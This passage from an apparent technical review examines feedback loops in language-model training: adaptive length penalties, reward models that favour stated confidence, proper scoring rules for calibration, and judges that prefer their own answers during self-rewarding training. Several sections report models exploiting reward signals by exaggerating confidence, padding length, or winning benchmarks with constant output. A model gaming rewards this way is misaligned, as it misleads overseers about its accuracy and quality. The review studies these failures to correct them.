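| Step | Excess tokens, integral only | λ, integral only | Excess tokens, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
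|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 85 | 25 | 135 |
| 2 | 31 | 104 | −19 | 104 |
| 3 | −20 | 112 | −36 | 77 |
| 6 | −102 | 66 | −15 | 49 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 57 |
| 12 | 103 | 49 | 2 | 61 |

Length oscillates indefinitely under the integral rule. The proportional term raises λ immediately and lowers it as soon as the excess shrinks, so length overshoots by 36 tokens instead of 102 and then settles. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero at the target, where it can't offset the 60 tokens that training adds.

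Stooke and colleagues add a third, derivative term that responds to the change since the last step. It raises λ when the measured cost is increasing, even if the cost is still within the limit. They ignore decreases, so that the term never slows an improvement. The three parts together give PID control (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase).

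The K values set the strength of each part. In a continuous-time version of the problem, the plain multiplier makes the policy behave like a weight on a spring, and the proportional term adds friction.

The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. The plain multiplier overshot or oscillated in most environments. Adding a proportional term removed most of the swings and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising the integral step size also reduced the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

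Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the plain multiplier on its robot tasks, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) dealt with several constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of settings was stable. An overseer who penalises length and confidence together might face the same difficulty.

*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) derives exact conditions for a simple version of the loop. The loop oscillates if the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's exceeds a²/(4c²), where a measures how strongly the reward pulls the policy back to its preferred behaviour and c measures how strongly the constrained quantity responds to the policy. The oscillations grow if the multiplier's step size exceeds a/c². A smaller step size for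 the multiplier therefore makes the loop more stable. Su and Cardie's smallest step size failed for a different reason, because λ began too high and the model collapsed before λ came down.

In Baelde's model, as in the surplus-token loop, limiting λ only turns growing swings into a repeating cycle. This resembles Su and Cardie's run with the largest step, where λ kept spiking and returning to zero. LEASH and LACONIC also rely on limiting λ and on one-sided penalties, rather than on proportional or derivative terms.

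*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also adapts the penalty, but without accumulating anything. It multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by a power of the model's current success rate on that problem. With an exponent of 1, a problem the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the full penalty. The penalty changes as soon as the success rate does, and it is smaller on hard problems, so the model has more room to reason about them.

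### An unusually easy loop to control

Few other corrections rely on such good measurements. A program counts tokens exactly, so errors in measuring length never affect λ. A program can also check the answers to mathematics problems, which shows when shorter responses start to become less accurate. Both measurements are taken at every step, and Su and Cardie's run had 420 steps, while Wolf and colleagues' reward models had four rounds. Su and Cardie could therefore watch the whole loop of measuring, correcting and training within one run. The overseer's standard also stayed the same throughout, because an answer key does not change as the policy does.

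The loop would be harder to control if a human or a model judged the answers. Suppose the judge marks terse answers wrong even when they are correct. Measured accuracy would fall as answers became shorter, and Su and Cardie's rule would remove the penalty while much of the padding remained.

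## Discounting a model's stated confidence

Overconfidence is harder to measure than length, because the overseer has to know how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers call the confidence figure a model writes in its answer "verbalised confidence", to distinguish it from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

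The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for half of its answers and 70% of those are right, while it gives 60% confidence for the other half and 50% of those are right. The ECE is then (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15.

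A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and writes "60%" after every answer has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence separates the two no better than chance.

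### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. They took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse answers to the same prompts, and made two copies of each, one ending with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. Every reward model they tested tended to prefer the confident copy, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

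In a comparison of published models, confidence scores were spread across the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

The paper's own training runs show the reward model's contribution more directly. One run trained an 8-billion-parameter model using PPO and an unmodified reward model, with a quarter of the single-turn prompts asking for a confidence score. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose on five of six tests. On GSM8K, where the model had to answer without showing its working, accuracy was 10.5% and ECE was 0.895, the value expected if the model claimed full confidence every time. When no training prompt asked for confidence, ECE fell on four of the six tests, partly because accuracy rose. Preference training therefore harmed calibration most when the reward model could see the confidence scores.

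### Two repairs, one with a moving standard

Leng and colleagues' first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They attached high and low confidence scores to both answers in each comparison and minimised

−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high)),

where R is the reward model's score, c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. The loss falls when the reward model prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

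The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer, then adjusts the resulting reward r̂:

adjusted reward = r̂ + w(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5).

The stated confidence s ranges from 0 to 1, w is 2, and m is a running average of past rewards. After each batch, the new m is 0.1 times the batch's average reward plus 0.9 times the old m. Confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above the recent average and lowers it for answers that score below it.

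| Training | ECE, CommonsenseQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | ECE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| PPO, unmodified reward | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Using a running average for m matters because the policy improves. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1. If m is 0, the answer is above average, and claiming full confidence raises its reward to 2. Once m has risen to 2, the same answer is below average, and claiming full confidence lowers its reward to 0. An overseer who left m at 0 would keep rewarding confidence in answers that were now below the policy's average.

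Leng and colleagues tested this by holding m at its initial value. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.225, compared with 0.046 when m was a slowly moving average and 0.082 when m was taken from the latest batch alone. With m fixed, accuracy and ECE again added up to almost 1, so the correction had done almost nothing. The correction may have gone stale, as described in earlier sections. But the initial m came from the reward model's evaluation data, not from the policy's answers, so it could have been wrong from the start.

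PPO-C seems to have lowered confidence generally, more than it taught the model to recognise its mistakes. On CommonsenseQA its AUROC was 0.58, about the same as before PPO. On GSM8K the model still reported about 90% confidence while getting about 10% of answers right. The formula may be partly responsible. Because the adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, the best report is full confidence when the expected reward is above average and none when it is below average, never something in between such as 60%. The formula also compares each answer's reward with the average, so even if every answer were correct, some would score below average and training would lower their confidence.

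Using both repairs together removed most of the benefit. ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.18, worse than with either repair alone.

### A discount that confirms itself

The overseer could instead estimate how much the model overstates its confidence and subtract that amount. This can go wrong even when the overseer knows whether every answer is correct, as the following example shows.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the expected score is

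0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = (q − 0.6)² + 0.24,

which is lowest at q = 0.6.

Now suppose the model used to claim 80% confidence in answers that were right 60% of the time. The overseer noticed, so it subtracts 0.2 from the stated confidence q before calculating the Brier score. The expected score becomes (q − 0.2 − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is lowest when the model reports 0.8. When the overseer measures the model again, it finds 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, the same 20-point gap it had assumed. This makes the discount look accurate, even though the discount is now the only reason the model exaggerates.

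| Points subtracted | Best report | Overconfidence measured next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 points |
| 10 | 70% | 10 points |
| 20 | 80% | 20 points |
| 30 | 90% | 30 points |

(Unlike a constant discount on the score, this one changes the incentive, because the overseer subtracts it from the confidence before squaring.)

In the terms used for surplus tokens, the response strength k is −1, since each point of correction adds a point of bias. Resetting the discount to the measured bias therefore leaves it unchanged, whatever its starting value, so the loop doesn't diverge, but it also doesn't correct a wrong discount. Hardt's method of estimating k from two successive changes fails because there are no changes to measure. The overseer would have to vary the discount deliberately, for example by dropping it for one round and checking whether the model's confidence returned to 60%.

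A small extra incentive to exaggerate makes the discount grow. Suppose the overseer also slightly prefers confident answers, which adds 0.04q to the reward, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the discount is d, the model maximises 0.04q − (q − d − 0.6)² by reporting 0.62 + d. With a discount of 20 points the model claims 82%, so the overseer raises the discount to 22 points and the model claims 84%. By the tenth round it claims 100%. After that, it cannot express more confidence when it is more likely to be right.

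Smaller steps only slow this growth. Shrinking each estimate works better. If the overseer divides the measured overconfidence by 1.25, the discount settles at 8 points and the overconfidence at 10. The overseer would get an honest 60% only by adding 2 points to the stated confidence before scoring it, instead of discounting it.

### Exaggeration that listeners expect

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) analyses a sender who has information that a receiver lacks and wants the receiver to think it is more favourable than it is. Although the sender loses something by misrepresenting the information, in equilibrium the sender almost always exaggerates.

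The receiver expects the sender to exaggerate and adjusts for it, so the exaggeration does not systematically deceive anyone. But the sender cannot simply stop, because the receiver would discount a truthful claim like any other and think the facts were worse than they are. The sender therefore keeps suffering the consequences of lying without fooling the receiver. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose employers do business with the companies the analysts rate.

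He also shows that claims with an upper limit cannot all remain informative. Each sender has to claim more than those with slightly worse facts, so senders with good facts eventually reach the limit and bunch together there. When the cost of lying is very high, most claims stay close to the truth, and when it is near zero, most senders make the highest claim. (Kartik's k is the cost of lying and is unrelated to response strength.) The 100% limit has the same effect on the model in the illustration.

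Several of his assumptions fail for a trained model:

- The receiver knows the sender's preferences and costs, and in equilibrium applies the right discount. An overseer has to estimate the discount from the previous policy's answers, and training then changes the policy.
- The sender knows the facts. A model may have little idea which of its answers are correct, as AUROC values near 0.5 suggest.
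- Lying costs the sender more and more as the lie grows. A model in training pays such a cost only if the reward includes one.
- The sender and receiver want different things. If their interests match, Kartik expects honest claims. In the first version of the illustration, the model gained nothing from seeming more confident than it was, yet the discount alone was enough to make it exaggerate.

The third point suggests scoring the model's stated confidence directly against whether its answers are correct. If claims carry no penalty of their own, "80%" can mean 60% as long as the model uses it and the overseer reads it that way. Direct scoring gives the number a fixed meaning, because the penalty for claiming 80% when the accuracy is 60% no longer depends on what the overseer expects.

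### Scoring confidence against correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way. Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess pays as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier score from that reward. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

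The last term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, so stating confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model also gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier score alone, an honest model that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of −0.24, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and claims zero confidence gets a higher reward of 0.

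The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that low confidence was often justified.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
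| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six datasets outside the training task, the average ECE was much lower than before but still large, at 0.21. On those datasets, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

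No one had to revise this correction as the model improved. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the best confidence to report under the same formula also rises from 60% to 80%. A fixed 20-point discount would have pushed the improved model to claim 100% confidence.

### Reward functions from overconfident to underconfident

Many other scoring rules also give a model its best expected score when it reports its true confidence, but they differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) orders eight reward functions from those that penalize overconfidence lightly to those that penalize underconfidence lightly.

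The Brier–log hybrid is at the underconfident end. If the model's stated confidence is q, it gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For a model that is right 60% of the time, claiming 80% reduces the expected reward by 0.077 compared with claiming 60%, while claiming 40% reduces it by 0.038. Under the Brier-based reward, either mistake reduces it by 0.04.

The hybrid also follows from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues (2026) proposed, as Tan and colleagues recount. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If the model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds t, adding up its scores over all values of t gives exactly the hybrid's formula.

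Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA. They trained Qwen 3 (4B) on one mathematics dataset and one version of HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 (E2B) on the modified HotpotQA, which lacks some of the source texts. The table shows Qwen 2.5's average confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Reward function | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, modified |
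|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.7 | 56.8 | 33.5 | 54.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18.3 | 8.2 | 33.1 | 22.9 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 2.4 | −0.8 | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4.2 | −3.6 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.5 | −2.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 |

Overconfidence-1000 barely differs from rewarding correctness alone, and the functions in the "overconfidence" family with lower numbers are closer to the Brier-based reward. The most overconfident models clearly came from the two functions that punish overconfidence least. Among the other functions, heavier punishment went with lower overconfidence much less consistently, and on ordinary HotpotQA every function left the model at least 10 points overconfident. Accuracy on DeepMath was also lower with a function that punishes overconfidence more heavily. It was 26% with the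 hybrid and 41% with the Brier-based reward.

Qwen 3 on DeepMath was the exception to the trend. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a high rate of badly formatted answers, which affected measured accuracy and therefore calibration.

A small average error can hide larger ones. On BigMath, the model trained with the Brier-based reward was only 2.4 points overconfident overall, but it was 19 points overconfident on hard questions and 9 points underconfident on easy ones. An overseer who subtracted 2.4 points from every stated confidence would only slightly reduce the error on hard questions and would increase it on easy ones.

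The same experiments show that too strong a penalty on confidence can reduce accuracy. Training Qwen 2.5 on the Brier score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets, as the algebra predicts. If the Brier penalty is doubled and the reward for correctness is kept, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right earns more reward on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. Some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer might prefer that to a guess, but the model also gave up on questions it could have answered. Accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath and hardly changed on BigMath.

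Other researchers have used proper scoring rules mainly to improve calibration. Tan and colleagues cite Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2026), who trained models on a logarithmic score with the most extreme confidence values clipped. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who applied a logarithmic score to each sentence of a longer answer. Scoring each sentence could be useful for essays and reports, where some claims are right and others wrong, but it requires a way to judge each claim.

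### When the overseer cannot check every answer

An overseer that can check only some answers can still use a proper scoring rule. Suppose it checks a random 5% and scores confidence only on those. The model's best report is still the true probability, provided the model cannot tell which answers the overseer will check. Kartik mentions random tax audits as a reason lying is costly, and these checks would work the same way. The training signal is weaker, though, because 95% of the reports have no effect.

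Another option is to train on questions with known answers and hope that the model's calibration carries over to questions without them. Damani and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their other tests also used questions with definite answers, and advice or literary criticism may be further from the training task.

If a judge's opinion replaces the answer key, a proper scoring rule teaches the model to predict the judge's verdict. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 70% of all answers, so the model scores best by reporting 70% confidence. It will look perfectly calibrated to an overseer who relies on the same judge. If confident wording also makes the judge more likely to accept an answer, the model can raise its apparent accuracy by claiming more confidence, and an honest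 prediction of the verdict may not score best. Hiding the confidence score from the judge, as PPO-C does with the reward model, removes that particular incentive.

If there is no usable way to check stated confidence, it may be safest to leave it out of the reward. Training then doesn't directly push it up or down, though it may still change as a side effect. Readers can discount the finished model's confidence based on its past record, but they will need a new record for the next model. As long as nobody trains the model on the discounted figures, the discount won't cause the overconfidence it is meant to correct.

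## Self-preference when the judge changes with the model

Many developers use a language model to judge answers, and some have the model being trained judge its own answers. Training then changes the judge along with the policy, so a developer who measures the judge's bias in one round will have a different judge in the next.

A judge can prefer its own answers without being biased, because they may be better. If a strong model solves 90% of a set of problems and a weak one solves 50%, a perfect judge will usually prefer the strong model's answers, and so should the strong model when it is the judge. Self-preference is the extra credit a judge gives its own text over equally good text from elsewhere. To measure it, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

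### Separating bias from merit

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, based their estimate on tasks with checkable answers: mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then examined the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

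When the largest Qwen judge chose its own answer on the mathematics problems, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of them. If the judge chooses its own answer in 94 of those 95 pairs and in 4 of the other 5, then about 96% of its choices for itself are correct, but it still chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

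That second figure probably overstates self-preference. A judge that misunderstood a problem may repeat its error when judging, and might favor any other model's answer that contained the same mistake. The experiment did not test this. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made it favor its own wrong answers less often, with a larger relative drop in mathematics and programming than on the multiple-choice questions. This fits the idea that some of the apparent self-preference is ordinary error.

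Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three other models as the standard. It measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%. This was higher than the 50.0% the rival model gave them but lower than the panel's 54.5%, so Qwen2.5-72B showed no self-preference by this measure.

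In Bradley–Terry terms, the measure is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ),

where δ is the true quality gap between the two answers and b is the judge's undeserved bonus for its own. The same bonus counts for more when the answers are close. A bonus of 0.5 raises the win rate by 12 points if the answers are equally good, but by only 2 points if the judge's own answer is already 3 points better. A measured excess therefore depends on the opponent as well as the judge, and a correction based on it may not suit a different opponent.

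The panel is an imperfect standard. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, so an excess of 2 or 3 points may mean little. Some of the differences were much larger, however. The excess was 25.6 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 points for the version with further training to follow instructions. (The base version also saw two worked examples in its prompt, which may account for part of the gap.)

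*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two strong models scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in these pairs and subtracted a baseline, measured on comparisons that did not involve its own answers, to remove any general preference for a style or position. They also required each judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large quality gap, because a judge that chose at random would otherwise look impartial.

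The matching was rough, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications in a deliberately difficult sample. Among the 20 models, the more capable ones often showed at least as much self-preference as the less capable ones. Asking judges to compare answers on several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

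### A model that trains on its own scores

All these studies tested finished models. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a model on its own judgements. They began with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
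2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for DPO, unless they tied.

The resulting model wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
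|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The model seemed to improve both as a writer and as a judge, but its answers also grew 42% longer in the first round and 64% longer in the second. The win rates are not adjusted for length, and they come from GPT-4, which may share the model's faults. Such judges can be badly wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which a model that gave the same output to every prompt achieved top win rates on automatic benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues also checked answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one, and later versions again did better against the baseline. But accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

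The last column of the table comes from a set of human-written answers, audit data that stayed fixed while the policy changed. It is evidence that the model became slightly better at judging those answers, but the model trained on its judgements of its own answers, which had more than doubled in length.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role to answering and judging, in which the model evaluates its own judgements. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, it then compared pairs of judgements and decided which was more accurate. The best and worst judgements became a DPO pair for training the model as a judge, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

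Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same procedure without judge training. But judge training lasted only two rounds, because the model quickly got worse at judging its own judgements. After one round of training, the share of cases in which it chose the judgement with the higher score rose from 63% to 98%. When two judgements gave the same score, the share in which it chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers also rose, from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

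A uniform rise in scores would not affect training, but these scores were reaching the top of the scale, which left less room to tell good answers from better ones.

The researchers already corrected for position by weighting each win by the share of all wins that went to the other position. After one round, the first position won 68% of comparisons, so a first-position win would count for about 0.32. But the first position won 88% of the time when the scores were equal, which calls for a weight of 0.12, and 56% when they differed, which calls for 0.44. The single weight therefore corrected too little when scores were equal and too much when they differed, even though the researchers estimated it from the current model.

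### The same length setting under two judges

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also corrects for length, but through how it chooses winners and losers rather than by subtracting points. It treats answers with nearly the top score as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. Among answers near the bottom, it picks the longest as the loser. A parameter ρ sets how wide these groups are. If scores run from 3 to 5, the top group includes answers scoring at least 4.8 when ρ is 0.1, and at least 4.2 when ρ is 0.4.

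The researchers varied ρ in the fourth round, with and without earlier judge training. Lengths are in characters.

| Judge | ρ | Length before the round | Length after | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 0 | 1,967 | 2,063 | 34.7% | 36.1% |
| No judge training | 0.1 | 1,967 | 2,005 | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| No judge training | 0.3 | 1,967 | 1,806 | 35.8% | 32.0% |
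| Judge training | 0 | 2,064 | 2,212 | – | – |
| Judge training | 0.3 | 2,064 | 2,127 | – | – |
| Judge training | 0.35 | 2,064 | 2,067 | – | – |
| Judge training | 0.4 | 2,064 | 2,003 | 39.4% | 39.5% |

With ρ set to 0.3, answers became 161 characters shorter under one judge and 63 characters longer under the other. The policies also differed, so judge training may not fully explain the difference, but a developer who reused the first model's setting for the second would have chosen badly. The value of ρ also affects quality. Without judge training, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 barely changed the length-controlled win rate but lowered the ordinary win rate by more than three points.

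### Why last round's correction may not fit

A correction for self-preference faces the same problem, because training changes both the judge's preferences and the text it judges. The gap between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B suggests how much the preferences can change. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in one uniform style, the excess for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Much of the judge's preference therefore seems to have been for a style of writing, and training for style could change the bias even if the judge stayed the same.

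A flat bonus for the judge's own text has no effect when the judge wrote every answer, but a judge may also favour the answers it is most likely to write. Suppose a model writes one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. As judge, it adds half the natural logarithm of each answer's probability to that answer's score, so the more common answer leads by 0.5 × ln(60/40), or about 0.20 points. Let β be 1, and let each round start from the previous policy.

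| Points taken off the familiar answer | Its probability, round by round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 64.8%, 71.3%, 79.7%, 88.6% | Heads for 100% |
| 0.15 every round | 60%, 61.3%, 63.1%, 65.8%, 69.7% | Heads for 100%, more slowly |
| 0.25 every round | 60%, 58.9%, 57.1%, 54.5%, 50.5% | The other answer takes over |
| The lead measured one round earlier | 60%, 64.8%, 67.0%, 68.1%, 68.7% | Settles near 69% |

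Each round of training adds the judge's lead to the policy's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the familiar answer. The lead is half the log-odds, so without a correction the log-odds grow by half every round. Subtracting exactly 0.203 points from the lead each round would hold the policy at 60%, but any error in that figure also grows by half every round. A fixed correction slightly too small only delays the drift, and one slightly too large eventually reverses it. Remeasuring the lead each round stops the growth even with a delay of one round, although the policy keeps the bias it picked up in the meantime. An overseer who measured the current judge on the current answers before each round could keep the policy at 60%.

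### A drop in the third round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested a method called DICE, which scores answers with DPO's implicit reward, β log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀ and p₁ are the policies before and after the previous round. Putting this score into the formula for the best policy, with p₁ as the new starting point, gives

p₂(y) = p₁(y) × (p₁(y)/p₀(y)) / Z.

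In the ideal case, the new round repeats the previous round's change. If the previous round doubled the odds of one answer over another, this round doubles them again, whether the first change was an improvement or a mistake. The actual method differs because it trains only on the best and worst of 16 answers to each prompt and mixes in some of the original preference data.

DICE also subtracts a length penalty, which it refits to the new policy's answers every round so that winning and losing answers have about the same average length. In the first round, this cut the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21. When the researchers trained only on the model's own pairs, doubling the penalty reduced average answer length from 2,109 characters to 876 and the length-controlled win rate from 18.9% to 14.4%.

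Refitting the penalty did not prevent a decline. The table gives length-controlled win rates for DICE and for a method that prompts the model to score its own answers, as Yuan and colleagues' method does.

| Model and source of scores | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
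| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

With DICE, both models lost most of their gains in the third round. With the prompted judge, Llama 3 ended up worse than it started. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round caused the declines, but they did not test for self-preference. Either overfitting to those prompts or a judge reinforcing its own preferences could produce this pattern.

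### Less confidence when rankings change

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent such a decline by comparing successive versions of the judge. The current and previous models each rank the same five answers to a prompt. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that both models order the same way, so 7 of the 10 possible pairs gives 0.7. The researchers average agreement over all prompts to get one number, C.

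CREAM keeps every training pair and uses C to soften the labels. Ordinary DPO always gains from pushing the winner's chance of beating the loser closer to 100%. CREAM's loss is

−C log σ(x) − (1 − C) log σ(−x),

where x is the winner's lead in the policy's implicit reward. This is lowest when σ(x) equals C. At 0.7, training stops widening the lead at about 0.85, and at 0.5 it aims for no lead at all. An unreliable judge therefore moves the policy less.

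Both methods in the table scored answers by log-probability ratios, as DICE does. The figures are Llama 3's average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers.

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

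Ordinary self-rewarding peaked after one round and then collapsed, while CREAM peaked after three and declined slowly. The score of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 49.4% to 40.1% after two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding but reached 50.5% with CREAM. These tests are scored against answer keys, so a biased judge can't explain the difference.

Successive versions of a model can still agree on a wrong judgement. After the first round of CREAM, successive versions of Llama 3 agreed on 92% of pairs, but the model's rankings were at most about 70% accurate. If both versions favour the same style, they will agree, and CREAM will train on that preference with high confidence. The method protects against judgements that fluctuate between versions, but not against a stable bias. Replacing the previous version with an outside reward model could expose such a bias, and in a one-round test this raised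 Llama 2's accuracy on four of five benchmarks.

### A guarantee about the loss

Wang and colleagues also prove a limited form of convergence for self-rewarding training without the softened labels. The "self-reward" in the proof is again a log-probability ratio, log(p(y)/p_ref(y)), where p_ref is a reference model. Each round has two steps. The first holds the model fixed and chooses the labels that minimise the loss, which means labelling whichever answer the model already favours as the winner. The second holds those labels fixed and chooses the model that minimises the loss. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so its value must approach a limit.

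The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum in every round, but not that the labels are correct. The labels only have to match the model's existing preferences, so a biased judge satisfies the conditions as well as a fair one. The theorem also doesn't show that the model itself stops changing. The ordinary self-rewarding runs used this kind of reward, and their accuracy fell to 68.6%.

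The proof also has a gap. It treats the loss as one function that keeps falling, but each new model writes new answers, and the next round measures the loss on those. A model can therefore reach a low loss on the old answers and start the next round with a higher loss on the new ones. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem handles this by limiting how much the data can change when the model changes, but the CREAM proof has no such limit.

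### Following self-preference through the rounds

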